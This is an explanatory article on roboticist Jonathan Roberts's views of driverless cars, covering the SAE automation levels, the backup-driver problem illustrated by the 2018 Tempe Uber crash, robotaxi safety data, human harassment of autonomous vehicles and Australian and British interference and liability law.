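# Jonathan Roberts on self-driving cars and their safety

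## Who Jonathan Roberts is and what he has said about driverless cars

Jonathan Roberts is a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia. He has spent much of his career making large machines drive themselves, mainly in mines. Since 2015 he has also commented for general readers on how close driverless cars are, what may happen when people share the road with them, and whether the law needs to change.

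A driverless or self-driving car (Roberts uses the terms interchangeably) is one driven by a computer. The computer has to work out where the car is, what surrounds it and what to do next. The journalist Amy Middleton described the usual equipment in *Are self-driving cars ready for the road?*, an article for the Australian science magazine Cosmos. Maps, satellite positioning, radar, lasers and cameras are used to locate the car. The cameras and laser scanners also detect objects and people, and read signs and traffic signals.

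### Career in vehicle automation

Roberts earned a degree in aerospace systems engineering at the University of Southampton in 1991 and a doctorate there in 1994. His QUT staff profile, *Professor Jonathan Roberts*, lists the field of the doctorate as computer vision, the use of computers to extract information from camera images. The biography attached to the World Economic Forum's *Six ways robots are used today that you probably didn’t know about* narrows this to computer vision for driverless cars. Roberts confirmed this in *The Future Of Mining*, an interview with the mine-safety trade journal AMSJ, where he described a PhD "in the area of self-driving cars" that concentrated on their vision systems. He was therefore working on the problem about fifteen years before Google began its self-driving car project in 2009.

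He moved to Australia straight after his doctorate and in 1995 joined CSIRO, the national research agency, which was then starting to study robots for mines. His first major project was to show how a dragline, an excavator that hauls its bucket across the ground on cables, could run automatically. The draglines he worked on weighed 3,500 tonnes. He also worked on 30-tonne underground haul trucks and on vehicles that load explosives.

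The CSIRO work closest to a driverless car was on the load-haul-dump vehicle, which scoops up ore underground, carries it through the tunnels and tips it into a crusher or truck. Roberts and his colleagues worked on a navigation system for it, which Caterpillar turned into a product. According to CSIRO's *Load Haul Dump (LHD) Automation* (2004), high-speed scanning lasers measure the tunnel walls, and the software steers by reacting continuously to what they detect rather than following a fixed path. As it drives, the vehicle builds a map of the surrounding tunnels and compares it with a simplified plan of the mine before continuing. The team first tried this in a simulated tunnel. CSIRO reports that in the commercial version, the vehicle travels on autopilot between its loading and dumping points.

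A driverless vehicle that works in a mine may not work on a street. Roberts told AMSJ that a mine is "actually far simpler than our public road network", and the trade publication Mining Technology likewise calls underground mines "relatively simple environments" for robot navigation. This is partly because a tunnel has walls on both sides for a laser to measure, and no rain or cyclists.

The larger difference between mines and public roads is who can enter them. *Adopt or develop?*, from the mining research organisation Mining3, points out that most mines are far from towns and heavily regulated, and that the operator controls how many people are on site and what kind. Nobody controls a public road in that way. Even on mines, human lapses cause most of the safety incidents involving autonomous mining, according to *Autonomous mining creating new benefits and skills*, an article from AusIMM,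 the Australasian mining profession's institute. The article also says that a driverless truck slows down, stops or steers round an obstacle or a staffed vehicle, and that the trucks behind it may then bunch up. It recommends planning mines so that people and driverless vehicles stay apart.

Mines can keep other people away from autonomous vehicles, and the industry has automated quickly. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) counts 1,070 autonomous haul trucks operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. But this is weak evidence about city streets, because a city cannot keep everyone else off them. Even for mining, Roberts listed robotic vehicles that can work safely around people, and around people driving ordinary mine vehicles, among the key developments still to come. The same difficulty arises on public roads when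 human-driven and self-driving cars share them, and in Cosmos he called this mixed traffic the main risk.

Roberts became research director of CSIRO's Autonomous Systems Laboratory before leaving for QUT in 2014. He now also directs the Australian Cobotics Centre, named after "cobots", robots that work alongside people. His QUT profile lists his main research interests as field robotics (robots that work outdoors or in other uncontrolled places) and robotics that involves human interaction, such as medical robotics. His selected publications include a 2009 paper on visual odometry for car-like vehicles, which uses camera images to estimate how far a vehicle has moved. His comments on the limits of sensors and software are close to his own research, but the profile has nothing on traffic law or motorists' behaviour, so his comments on legislation or angry drivers are an informed engineer's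 opinions.

### His statements in order of date

Roberts is known to have written one article on driverless cars. His other known public comments on the subject come from four interviews, three of which are undated.

- February 2015. Roberts (2015), in *What happens when a self-driving car meets a road rage driver?*, wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics address general readers. South Australia was then planning to change its road legislation to allow driverless cars, and Britain had just begun limited trials. The article is about how human drivers will treat the machines, and every word of it is his.
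- March 2016. The Guardian interviewed him, so a journalist selected the remarks that appeared.
- Undated, probably late 2016 or after. This is Middleton's Cosmos article, which gives some of his views in quotation marks and others in her own paraphrase. She mentions an Uber fleet already operating in Pittsburgh, and Uber began carrying passengers there in September 2016.
- Undated, perhaps about 2017. The AMSJ interview prints his answers in question-and-answer form. Its subject is mining, and driverless cars come up as a source of technology for mine vehicles. He speaks of working within the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, where he became a chief investigator in 2017, though he may have had some part in it earlier.
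- Undated. 2SER's *Driverless Cars* announces a radio interview with the presenter Phillip Leason. The Sydney station published no transcript with it. The announcement does contain a prediction, that governments will need "a little while longer" to judge the cars safe enough for regular traffic, but the wording is the station's. It is close enough to a passage in the 2015 article to suggest that the producer had read it.

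This list may be incomplete. QUT calls Roberts a frequent contributor to The Conversation on robotics and the use of technology in society, and other articles of his there may touch on cars. The Australian Science Media Centre held an online briefing for journalists on driverless cars on 2 November 2015, but its *I, Drive* (2015) does not list Roberts among the five speakers. He was the guest on a Robohub podcast, *Outdoor autonomous systems with Jonathan Roberts* (2013), whose advertised topics included a robot helicopter, an underwater vehicle and a museum robot, but not cars. No comment by him on a particular crash has been found, and the remark in Cosmos about the death of a Tesla driver is Middleton's.

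### The levels of automation

"Self-driving" covers a wide range of machines. Engineers classify them with J3016, a scale published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. The scale has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, although Middleton writes of five. The table follows SAE's public chart (SAE, 2021) and uses its examples.

| Level | Example | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
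| 0 | Automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warning | All the driving |
| 1 | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control | The driving, with continuous help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together | The driving, which now consists largely of supervision |
| 3 | A "traffic jam chauffeur" | Taking over when the system asks |
| 4 | A local driverless taxi | Nothing, within the conditions the system is designed for |
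| 5 | As Level 4, but everywhere and in all conditions | Nothing |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with their feet off the pedals and hands off the steering wheel. From Level 3 upwards, that person is not driving while the system is engaged.

SAE assigns these roles based on the system's design. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". A level therefore defines what the human is supposed to do, whether or not people actually do it.

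Middleton also writes, in her own words and not Roberts's, that Level 1 is already in widespread use in the form of cruise control. This is too loose, because SAE's example is adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates to keep a distance from the car in front. SAE reserves Levels 1 to 5 for systems that carry out part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis, so emergency braking, which is momentary, is Level 0. Plain cruise control only holds the speed the driver has set and cannot respond to a slower car ahead, so it looks like a poor candidate for Level 1. Middleton's statement is right about the adaptive kind but probably wrong about the plain kind, which most readers will have had in mind.

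Roberts's contribution in Cosmos is an explanation of Levels 3 and 4. Level 3, he said, means that "a driver need not be alert in some situations". Middleton adds, in her own words, that these situations might be freeways or familiar surroundings, and that the driver must be ready to take over if something unexpected happens. Without that addition, the quotation could suggest that a Level 3 driver may fall asleep, whereas the standard lets the driver stop watching the road but still requires them to respond when the system alerts them. *How will Automated Vehicles change our driving laws?* (2021), a fact sheet from Roberts's own university, QUT, uses the clumsier but more exact term "fallback-ready occupant" for this person.

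His description of Level 4 needs no correction. He told Middleton that the driver "can completely check out in certain driving conditions" and is not expected to be able to regain control. This agrees with SAE's chart, which states that Level 4 features will not require anyone to take over, and with the fact sheet, which describes the human as simply an occupant while the system is engaged. The limit to "certain driving conditions" distinguishes Level 4 from Level 5. A Level 4 car may drive itself on the freeway but still need a human driver for the local roads at either end. Roberts added, in Middleton's paraphrase, that some companies consider Level 3 undesirable and aim to go straight to Level 4.

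### Backup driver, passengers only, empty car

In the 2015 article Roberts did not use the SAE levels at all. He sorted self-driving cars by who is inside.

A car with a backup driver has a competent person behind the wheel who is expected to take over when the computer fails. Carmakers, research laboratories and Google had all demonstrated such cars, and they were the kind most people had seen on the television news. The backup driver may be a test driver, whose job is to watch a machine under development, or the owner of a Level 3 car, who bought it in order to stop watching. Roberts was referring to the owner when he called it "problematic" to assume that the backup driver is paying enough attention.

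Roberts's passengers-only category covers cars whose occupants have no means of taking control. He compared riding in one to teaching his teenage son to drive, which he was doing most weekends at the time. He wrote that he sat in the passenger seat without any controls while "an autonomous, yet not fully competent system" did the driving. His category is narrower than SAE Level 4, which allows cars with or without pedals and a steering wheel, so an occupant who doesn't have to take over may still be able to.

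Roberts gave the example of a robotaxi, which drives empty to the customer who called it and then carries passengers who cannot be asked to drive. He observed that many people take taxis "precisely to avoid the responsibility of driving". A single robotaxi may switch between driving empty and carrying passengers dozens of times a day.

The SAE scale has no separate level for empty cars, since the computer's task is the same whether or not anyone is aboard. Roberts put them in their own category because he was thinking about the people outside. An angry motorist has no driver to confront or passenger to frighten in an empty car, and a thief has no witness on board. He judged that backup drivers' inattention was "nothing compared to" the problems of cars that carry only passengers or nobody.

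## Is the technology ready, and can a human take over?

In his 2015 article for The Conversation, Roberts wrote that driverless cars needed systems to deal with bad weather, better sensing of pedestrians and bicycles, and an ability to handle "other less predictable elements encountered on the road". He thought a lot of work remained before most people would consider the cars safe enough for normal traffic, and he expected the "people issues" to be even harder. In Cosmos, he said the systems then on trial on Australian roads could not cope with bad weather.

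The Cosmos article is confusing about how ready the technology was. At the top, Middleton describes the technology and infrastructure as "still some way off", but she later writes that "it's not technology holding us back" in Australia. She attributes to Roberts the view that integrating the cars into society is the tricky part, then quotes him as saying, "It is very hard to create a reliable self-driving car." The claim that technology isn't the obstacle is Middleton's and can't be taken as Roberts's opinion. His remarks are consistent if "reliable" means reliable among human drivers, because he went straight on to name mixed traffic as the main risk. A car that can't predict what nearby drivers will do has a technical problem as well as a social one.

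Reliability is still hard to achieve. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. We can't infer much from this about the best commercial robotaxis, but it suggests that a car with working sensors and software can still be far from safe.

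### The argument about backup drivers

Roberts's doubt about backup drivers can be set out as a short argument:

1. When the computer fails, safety depends on a person who is paying enough attention to take over suddenly.
2. The point of a self-driving car is to let that person "kick back and relax".
3. So the safeguard is likely to be missing when the car needs it.

The first premise holds for any car that relies on a human as its last defence. The premise about relaxing, which Roberts introduced with an "if", is less secure. It fits the owner of a Level 3 car but not a test driver. So the argument, as he stated it, leaves open whether a trained, paid person could do the job.

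Level 3 is designed so that the person may stop watching but must still respond to an alert. Hussein Dia, an associate professor writing for Swinburne University in 2018, called this the most dangerous stage of development because of the handover, and wanted it banned from open roads. A company that skips Level 3, as Roberts said some intended to, has to build a car that can handle emergencies on its own. That is harder, but the company no longer has to rely on a distracted customer to take over.

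Defenders of Level 3 can reply that the car asks for help, and that an early enough request gives the person time to look up and understand the road. The law professor Gary Marchant argued in Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots* that a human should take over before the car meets a situation it cannot handle, because a last-minute rescue is unlikely to work. The car can ask early when its computer can foresee a limit, such as the end of a mapped area, but not when the computer has not detected that anything is wrong.

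### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo, was driving itself with a single backup driver behind the wheel. Roberts is not known to have commented on the crash, but it is the hardest test of his argument because the backup driver was there to watch.

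The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
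| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay before any emergency response |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
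| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, although early accounts, including one in Scientific American within days, supposed that they had missed her. The software misinterpreted the data. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block. Besides "improved sensing", Roberts's phrase from 2015, a car therefore needs to predict where pedestrians are going in order to avoid them.

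Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. The company introduced the one-second delay because it feared the car would brake violently for false alarms, and the car gave no alert when the delay began. If braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

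The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. A human could probably have saved her, but the safeguard failed for the reason Roberts had given three years earlier.

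The crash could instead be blamed on one employee's misconduct. The operator was breaking Uber's rule against phones, and nobody had marketed the car to her as a chance to relax. Dia treated the test as Level 3, while the NTSB described the system's intended level as 4, but in either case her job was to monitor it. The NTSB named her failure to do so as the probable cause.

But the agency also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than it requires. Researchers have found this in aviation and air traffic control, among other settings, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. This strengthens Roberts's argument, which no longer needs its premise about relaxing, because even someone whose job is to watch the car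 may pay less attention if it drives well enough. Engineers who improve the computer, but not enough to do without a human, can therefore make the human a worse backup.

### Can the car watch its driver?

The best reply to Roberts is that a car can check whether its driver is paying attention. Middleton describes a Tesla-based test vehicle from Bosch and the Victorian Government that has technology to assess the driver's alertness. After the Tempe crash, Uber adopted a version of this check that used a camera to detect when the operator had looked away from the road for several seconds, then alerted a second operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber already had cameras facing its operators before the crash, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash the company had cut its crews from two people to one.

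Live monitoring would probably have helped in Tempe. The operator's 26.5-second look came more than 23 minutes before the crash, so an alert then would have given Uber time to stop the drive. The operator also looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An alert about the final glance might have come too late, because that glance began only six seconds before impact.

Driver monitoring is weaker as a general answer. A camera can detect where drivers are looking, which is not quite the same as whether they are thinking about the road. A more serious problem is that monitoring answers the argument only by making drivers watch the road, when customers wanted a car that let them relax. Requiring this is reasonable in a test car or a Level 2 system. In a Level 3 car, monitoring can confirm that the driver is awake and in the seat, but requiring constant watching would in effect turn the car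 into a Level 2 system.

Tesla's safety figures don't clearly count against Roberts here. The company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system drives while a human watches, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) treats driver monitoring as part of any defensible case for its safety. Tesla says cars using the system travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision, against about 0.7 million for a US benchmark. If the comparison were fair, it would be good evidence that supervision works, but the benchmark includes many older cars with no safety technology, and Tesla's drivers may differ from the average. The figure also doesn't separate the computer's contribution to safety from that of the people correcting it.

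### The technical gaps in 2026

Researchers at the University of Queensland made those corrections frequently when they drove a Tesla Model Y with the same system every day for more than 100 days. In *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, Zheng (2026) reports that the team intervened on every trip and had more than 500 safety-critical events, which he defines as times when the driver had to intervene or the system revealed an important limitation.

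Zheng describes all three of the gaps that Roberts identifies. The system lost accuracy in harsh or variable weather that obscured lane markings and road edges. It misidentified e-scooter riders as pedestrians, who behave very differently. It also failed to slow for a merge when the other vehicle did not slow either, and once might have stopped on a railway track if Zheng had not slammed on the brakes.

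Yet most of the trouble came from everyday situations, which don't quite fit Roberts's phrase "less predictable elements". The car weaved almost every time it approached one small bridge. In places with time-restricted speed limits, such as school zones, the team had to intervene more than 90% of the time, even though school zones are very predictable. Zheng also thought the car was far more capable than many people realise, and often smoother than a human driver.

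This was one car in one state, and Zheng gives neither the distance driven nor a human comparison, so nobody can derive a crash rate from the 500 events. The drivers were also researchers looking for errors, so their success in catching them is poor evidence that an ordinary owner would catch them in their second year with the car.

Driverless robotaxis have a much better record. Waymo, the former Google self-driving car project, is the only operator to publish data on enough miles for a proper comparison. Its peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched for vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections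 than the benchmark, and significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Their crash rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the eleven crash types.

A company's study of its own cars needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, provided one in Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), *Rise of the machines*. Robotaxi operators must report even trivial bumps, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so the researchers read hundreds of incident narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

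Waymo has since extended its count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. Teoh and colleagues put the corresponding rates at 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo counts injuries too slight for a police report, and it raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The reduction is slightly over 80% in both comparisons despite these differences, which is a good reason to believe it. Part of the reduction comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure, and nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the institute's crash sample were empty.

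The evidence that Waymo has largely closed Roberts's gap for pedestrians and cyclists depends on the company's own figures. The institute's sample contained one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to support a conclusion. In Waymo's larger count, its cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes where average human drivers would have had about 93, and 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation.

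How a car handles unpredictable events is harder to judge from crash rates, because it can respond badly without hitting anything. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points to incidents in which Waymos passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles, which a count of collisions leaves out. The human crash rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier benchmark than the crash rate of careful, sober drivers.

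Bad weather is the only gap Roberts mentioned both in 2015 and in Cosmos, and it is the hardest one to judge from the robotaxi figures. In the institute's comparison, 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of the crashes involving human drivers. But neither Waymo nor the human data record how many miles were driven in the wet, so the low share could mean that the cars handle rain well or that they seldom drove in it.

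## How human drivers may treat driverless cars, and what the law should do

In his 2015 article for The Conversation, Roberts singled out one of the "people issues", that other road users may deliberately misbehave around self-driving cars. He did not say why this should be harder to fix than bad weather or poor sensing. A likely reason is that drivers, unlike the weather, can learn how the car reacts and take advantage of it.

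When he told Middleton that the mix of human-driven and self-driving cars was "very hard to deal with", he was probably referring partly to deliberate misbehaviour. But mixed traffic would be hard even if every driver were polite. The National Transport Commission, which designs transport reforms for Australia's governments, notes in its policy paper *The regulatory framework for automated vehicles in Australia* (2022) that a computer may not be able to judge another driver's behaviour from eye contact, as people do. The failed merge that Zheng described may have been this kind of misunderstanding.

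Waymo's crash record on roads shared with human drivers is evidence that mixed traffic isn't the main risk today, at least for accidents. But crash counts don't measure how often people cut in front of the cars or harass them, which worried Roberts more.

### Road rage with nobody to confront

Until now, Roberts wrote, road rage had only occurred between people. He cited an Australian expert's view that drivers with road rage tend to target "victims they can dominate". He also cited surveys in which almost half of 3,000 British respondents admitted to sometimes acting aggressively behind the wheel, and up to 80% of Canadian drivers admitted to road rage. In the British survey, which an insurance company ran, "sometimes acting aggressively" could mean just honking, so the figures suggest that anger is common without showing that attacks are.

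Roberts asked what would happen when an angry driver found nobody at the wheel of the other car, but he left the question open. The anger might disappear because only a machine had caused the annoyance, or grow because there was no driver to confront. The driver might turn on the passengers, or try to dominate the car itself to prove that a human is better than a machine. Roberts was "certain" only that most people would treat robotaxis as they treat human-driven cars, including with road rage.

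Driverless cars could both calm human drivers and make their aggression worse. An empty driver's seat gives people one less reason to get angry, but it also removes the restraints of fearing that the other driver will hit back and feeling sympathy for someone who is frightened. Fewer people might lose their temper, but those who did might go further. This is a guess, and surveys of road rage between humans can't settle it.

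### The learner-driver analogy

While teaching his son to drive, Roberts saw people spin their wheels in front of the learner's car and overtake it aggressively. He wondered whether the same people would play "reckless games" with self-driving cars, or try to "break" them by putting them in dangerous positions.

Driverless cars resemble learner drivers in some ways. Other drivers can recognise a learner by the L-plate and many robotaxis by the sensors on the roof. Both tend to keep to the rules and to hesitate where an experienced driver would go. TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study* describes research by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear, in which some aggressive drivers expected to treat the cars like "learner drivers".

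But bullies can't frighten or humiliate a computer as they can a learner. If they want a reaction, the analogy works better for a robotaxi with passengers than for an empty one. Learners also gain experience and take off their plates, whereas a robotaxi remains recognisable however well it drives. And learners differ from one another, but a fleet usually runs the same software, so a trick that works on one car will probably work on all of them until the company changes the code.

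### Pushing in on a car that always yields

Roberts moves quickly from rage to reckless games to theft, but the motives differ. An angry driver wants to punish someone, a thief wants the cargo, and many of the people who exploit a cautious car may only want to get home sooner. One respondent in the Goodyear research thought it would be easy to "nip around" self-driving cars when they stopped, and another expected to overtake them all the time because the cars would stick to the rules.

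An example with invented numbers shows the temptation. Suppose a driver reaches a merge at the same moment as another car. Pushing in saves her five seconds if the other car yields and causes a crash if it doesn't. She would rather lose 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, than crash.

- If one human driver in 500 would refuse to yield, pushing in saves her about 5 seconds on average but costs her 20 in crash risk. She waits.
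- If the other car is a computer that she knows will always yield, the crash risk is zero. She saves five seconds every time, so she pushes in.

With these numbers, pushing in is worthwhile for the driver whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 2,000. She needn't be angry to do it, and depending on who had priority, she may not be breaking the law.

The robotaxi's passengers suffer first, because they wait at every merge, and TechRadar warns that the roads could become less efficient. Pedestrians and cyclists could also exploit the cars by dashing out in front of them. Exploiting the cars' caution becomes dangerous when someone leaves a gap too short for any car to stop in, or when the robotaxi brakes hard and the driver behind isn't ready. A company can't sensibly respond by programming its cars not to brake now and then. It can make them more assertive, for instance by having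 them edge forward at a merge, but that gives up some of the caution that makes them safe.

TechRadar replies that the cars carry cameras, so a driver who hits one will find it hard to escape or to hide who was at fault, and will then pay more for insurance. This is a good answer to hit-and-run drivers. Because even an empty car may well record thieves, cameras also help against the theft Roberts imagined, in which people hunt empty cars, spoof them (deceive their sensors or software) into driving into a waiting truck, and steal the cargo.

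The reply is much weaker against pushing in. Insurance deters drivers by raising the cost of a crash, and the driver in the example doesn't expect to crash. Her insurer is unlikely even to hear about a manoeuvre that ended without a collision.

### Attacks since 2015

People have attacked self-driving cars, though often not in the way Roberts described. In Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing its vans, police had recorded about twenty incidents by the end of 2018. People threw rocks and slashed a tyre. Some drivers tried to force the vans off the road, which is very close to Roberts's "reckless games". In August 2018 a man pointed a revolver at a van with a backup driver inside. He told police that he hated the vehicles and that Uber had killed someone.

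Later cases in California mostly involved people on foot. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. On 10 February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. In June 2025, people burned several more Waymos during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids.

The people who placed the cones exploited the car's caution to make a political point. The man in Chandler had a grievance against the whole industry. None of this looks much like a motorist losing his temper because a particular car held him up. The fires fit Roberts's concern about empty cars, but the Chandler cases show that a person behind the wheel doesn't always deter an attacker, and the cameras didn't prevent the fires.

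These cases are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Waymo's cars drive so many miles that attacks could be very rare per mile despite a few notorious fires, while minor harassment may never reach the police or the news. The Goodyear research doesn't show how common it is either, because it recorded what people said they would do, and drivers who boast to a researcher about bullying driverless cars may behave better in traffic.

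### Does interference need its own offence?

Roberts ended his discussion of abuse by asking whether "reckless or dangerous interference with an autonomous vehicle" called for new laws, but he didn't answer. Much of what worried him is already illegal when the victim is a human driver, and a person who uses another car to interfere with a driverless one is still bound by the ordinary rules for drivers.

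Australia's planned reforms build on this. According to the National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, a consultation paper from April 2024, existing laws against driving that deliberately creates a serious safety risk will also protect automated vehicles. Governments will update the road rules on traffic hazards so that drivers, pedestrians and cyclists must not illegally obstruct the cars. The existing laws would deal with someone who swerves at a robotaxi for fun, and the updated rules look suited to the traffic cones.

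The commission also wants separate offences for third-party interference. Its examples are mostly technical, such as hacking the software, carrying out unauthorised repairs, and switching on a driving system that the company has disabled. Its 2022 framework placed the offence in state and territory law and said it should cover attempts from both inside and outside the vehicle. The 2024 paper proposed interference provisions in the national law as well. The National Transport Commission's *How people will interact with an Automated Driving System* adds that interference may be accidental, whereas Roberts had deliberate abuse in mind.

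Queensland, where Roberts works, may already have some of the laws needed. The 2022 framework notes that the state's offence of dangerous operation of a motor vehicle can include interference, and that its criminal code covers computer hacking.

Britain has gone further on paper. Section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds an offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It builds on an older offence of causing danger to road users, which covers people who deliberately put objects on a road or interfere with vehicles or traffic signs when the danger is obvious. Prosecutors would have to prove three things:

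1. The person committed the older offence.
2. That conduct caused an authorised self-driving car to break a traffic rule.
3. The car's breach killed or seriously injured someone else.

Someone who covered a stop sign, causing a self-driving car to drive through the junction and kill a cyclist, could therefore face up to 14 years in prison. This offence would not apply if the covered sign misled a human driver, though others might. Parliament has passed the section, but ministers have not brought it into force, and it does not extend to Scotland. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), also extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism to self-driving equipment and its software.

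In answer to Roberts's question, lawmakers probably need little new law against reckless driving around these cars, but some against deceiving or altering them. Neither country's interference offence naturally fits a driver who pushes in at a merge. The police can already fine her if she fails to give way when she should. If she only takes a gap that a cautious car leaves open, it is hard to see what a new offence would forbid.

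### Who is liable for a crash?

Roberts is not known to have said who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. Liability is a harder question for existing law than interference is. Tranter found in *The Challenges of Autonomous Motor Vehicles for Queensland Road and Criminal Laws* that the state's road rules assume a driver in control and that its dangerous-driving offences require a person who operates the vehicle. He thought much of this law could be adapted, but did not address compensation. A national review in 2016 found more than 700 barriers to automated vehicles in Australian laws.

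The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* states that current laws do not allow for the use of driverless cars on public roads, although trials take place. For now, this lets Australia avoid much of the problem. A person using driver assistance remains responsible for operating the car and must step in when safety requires it. This applies to owners of Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Owners in Australia and New Zealand had driven more than 160 million kilometres using it by October 2026, according to a Tesla submission quoted in Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026).

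The rule is clear about who must supervise, but it doesn't settle every claim after a crash. *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here*, which Haghani co-wrote, lists responsibility for crashes among the unresolved questions. Australia doesn't require makers of these systems to share data on crashes or near-misses, so the evidence often stays with the company, and a driver who believes the software caused a crash may struggle to prove it. Once a car meets the national design rules, its maker can also change the software without first submitting safety data.

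The planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law would make a company responsible for the safety of each driving system for as long as it is on the road. While the system is driving, the company, not the person in the car, would have to ensure that it obeys the road rules. Someone in a Level 3 car would still need a licence and would have to stay sober and take over when asked. If the car ran a red light, a new regulator would investigate whether the company had breached its duty to keep the system safe so far as is reasonably practicable. A breach could bring a fine, and in the most serious cases an executive who failed in their own duties could go to prison.

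The company responsible for a driverless car's safety would not necessarily pay for every crash. For injuries, the 2022 framework relies mainly on the compulsory insurance schemes that already cover road accidents. Its principle is that a victim should be no better or worse off because a computer was driving. The states and territories still had to work out how their schemes would cover such injuries and recover the money. Someone whose fence or parked car was damaged would have to bring a private claim. The framework postponed deciding whether injured people should have a special right to sue the company.

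In Britain, a person in a position to take control of an authorised car would generally not be guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. They would lose this immunity if the car asked them to take over and the time allowed ran out. *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that insurers would compensate other road users first and then recover the money from the party responsible. The British system isn't complete either, as in June 2026 the government was still consulting, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the safety principles it will use to authorise the cars.

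Liability is more complicated when a stranger's interference causes the crash. Under the Australian framework, the company is not responsible for what third parties do, but it must consider foreseeable misuse and malicious interference when it assesses risks. After the cases in Chandler and San Francisco, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen someone putting a cone on the bonnet or swerving at its car. If the car responded by stopping in a live traffic lane and someone ran into it, the regulator could examine the company's design while the police pursued the person who interfered.

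None of this is law in Australia yet. In 2022 ministers planned to have the whole framework working by the end of 2026, but Tesla's submission gave 2029 as the expected date.

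## How soon driverless cars would come, and how roads would change

Roberts was sure that driverless cars would come, but less sure when. In his 2015 article for The Conversation, he wrote, "I am sure that robot cars will be part of the future", but he thought it "may be a while" before they regularly drove themselves along city and suburban streets. In Cosmos, Middleton paraphrases him as saying that their arrival is difficult to predict.

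In the 2015 article, Roberts also thought that his son, who was learning to drive, might one day have to teach his own children, but he very much doubted that the son would ever teach grandchildren of his own. If each generation has children at about 30, the son's children will learn around 2045 and his grandchildren around 2075. Roberts wrote that L-plates might then disappear, leaving only H-plates, which would help the robots "watch out for us".

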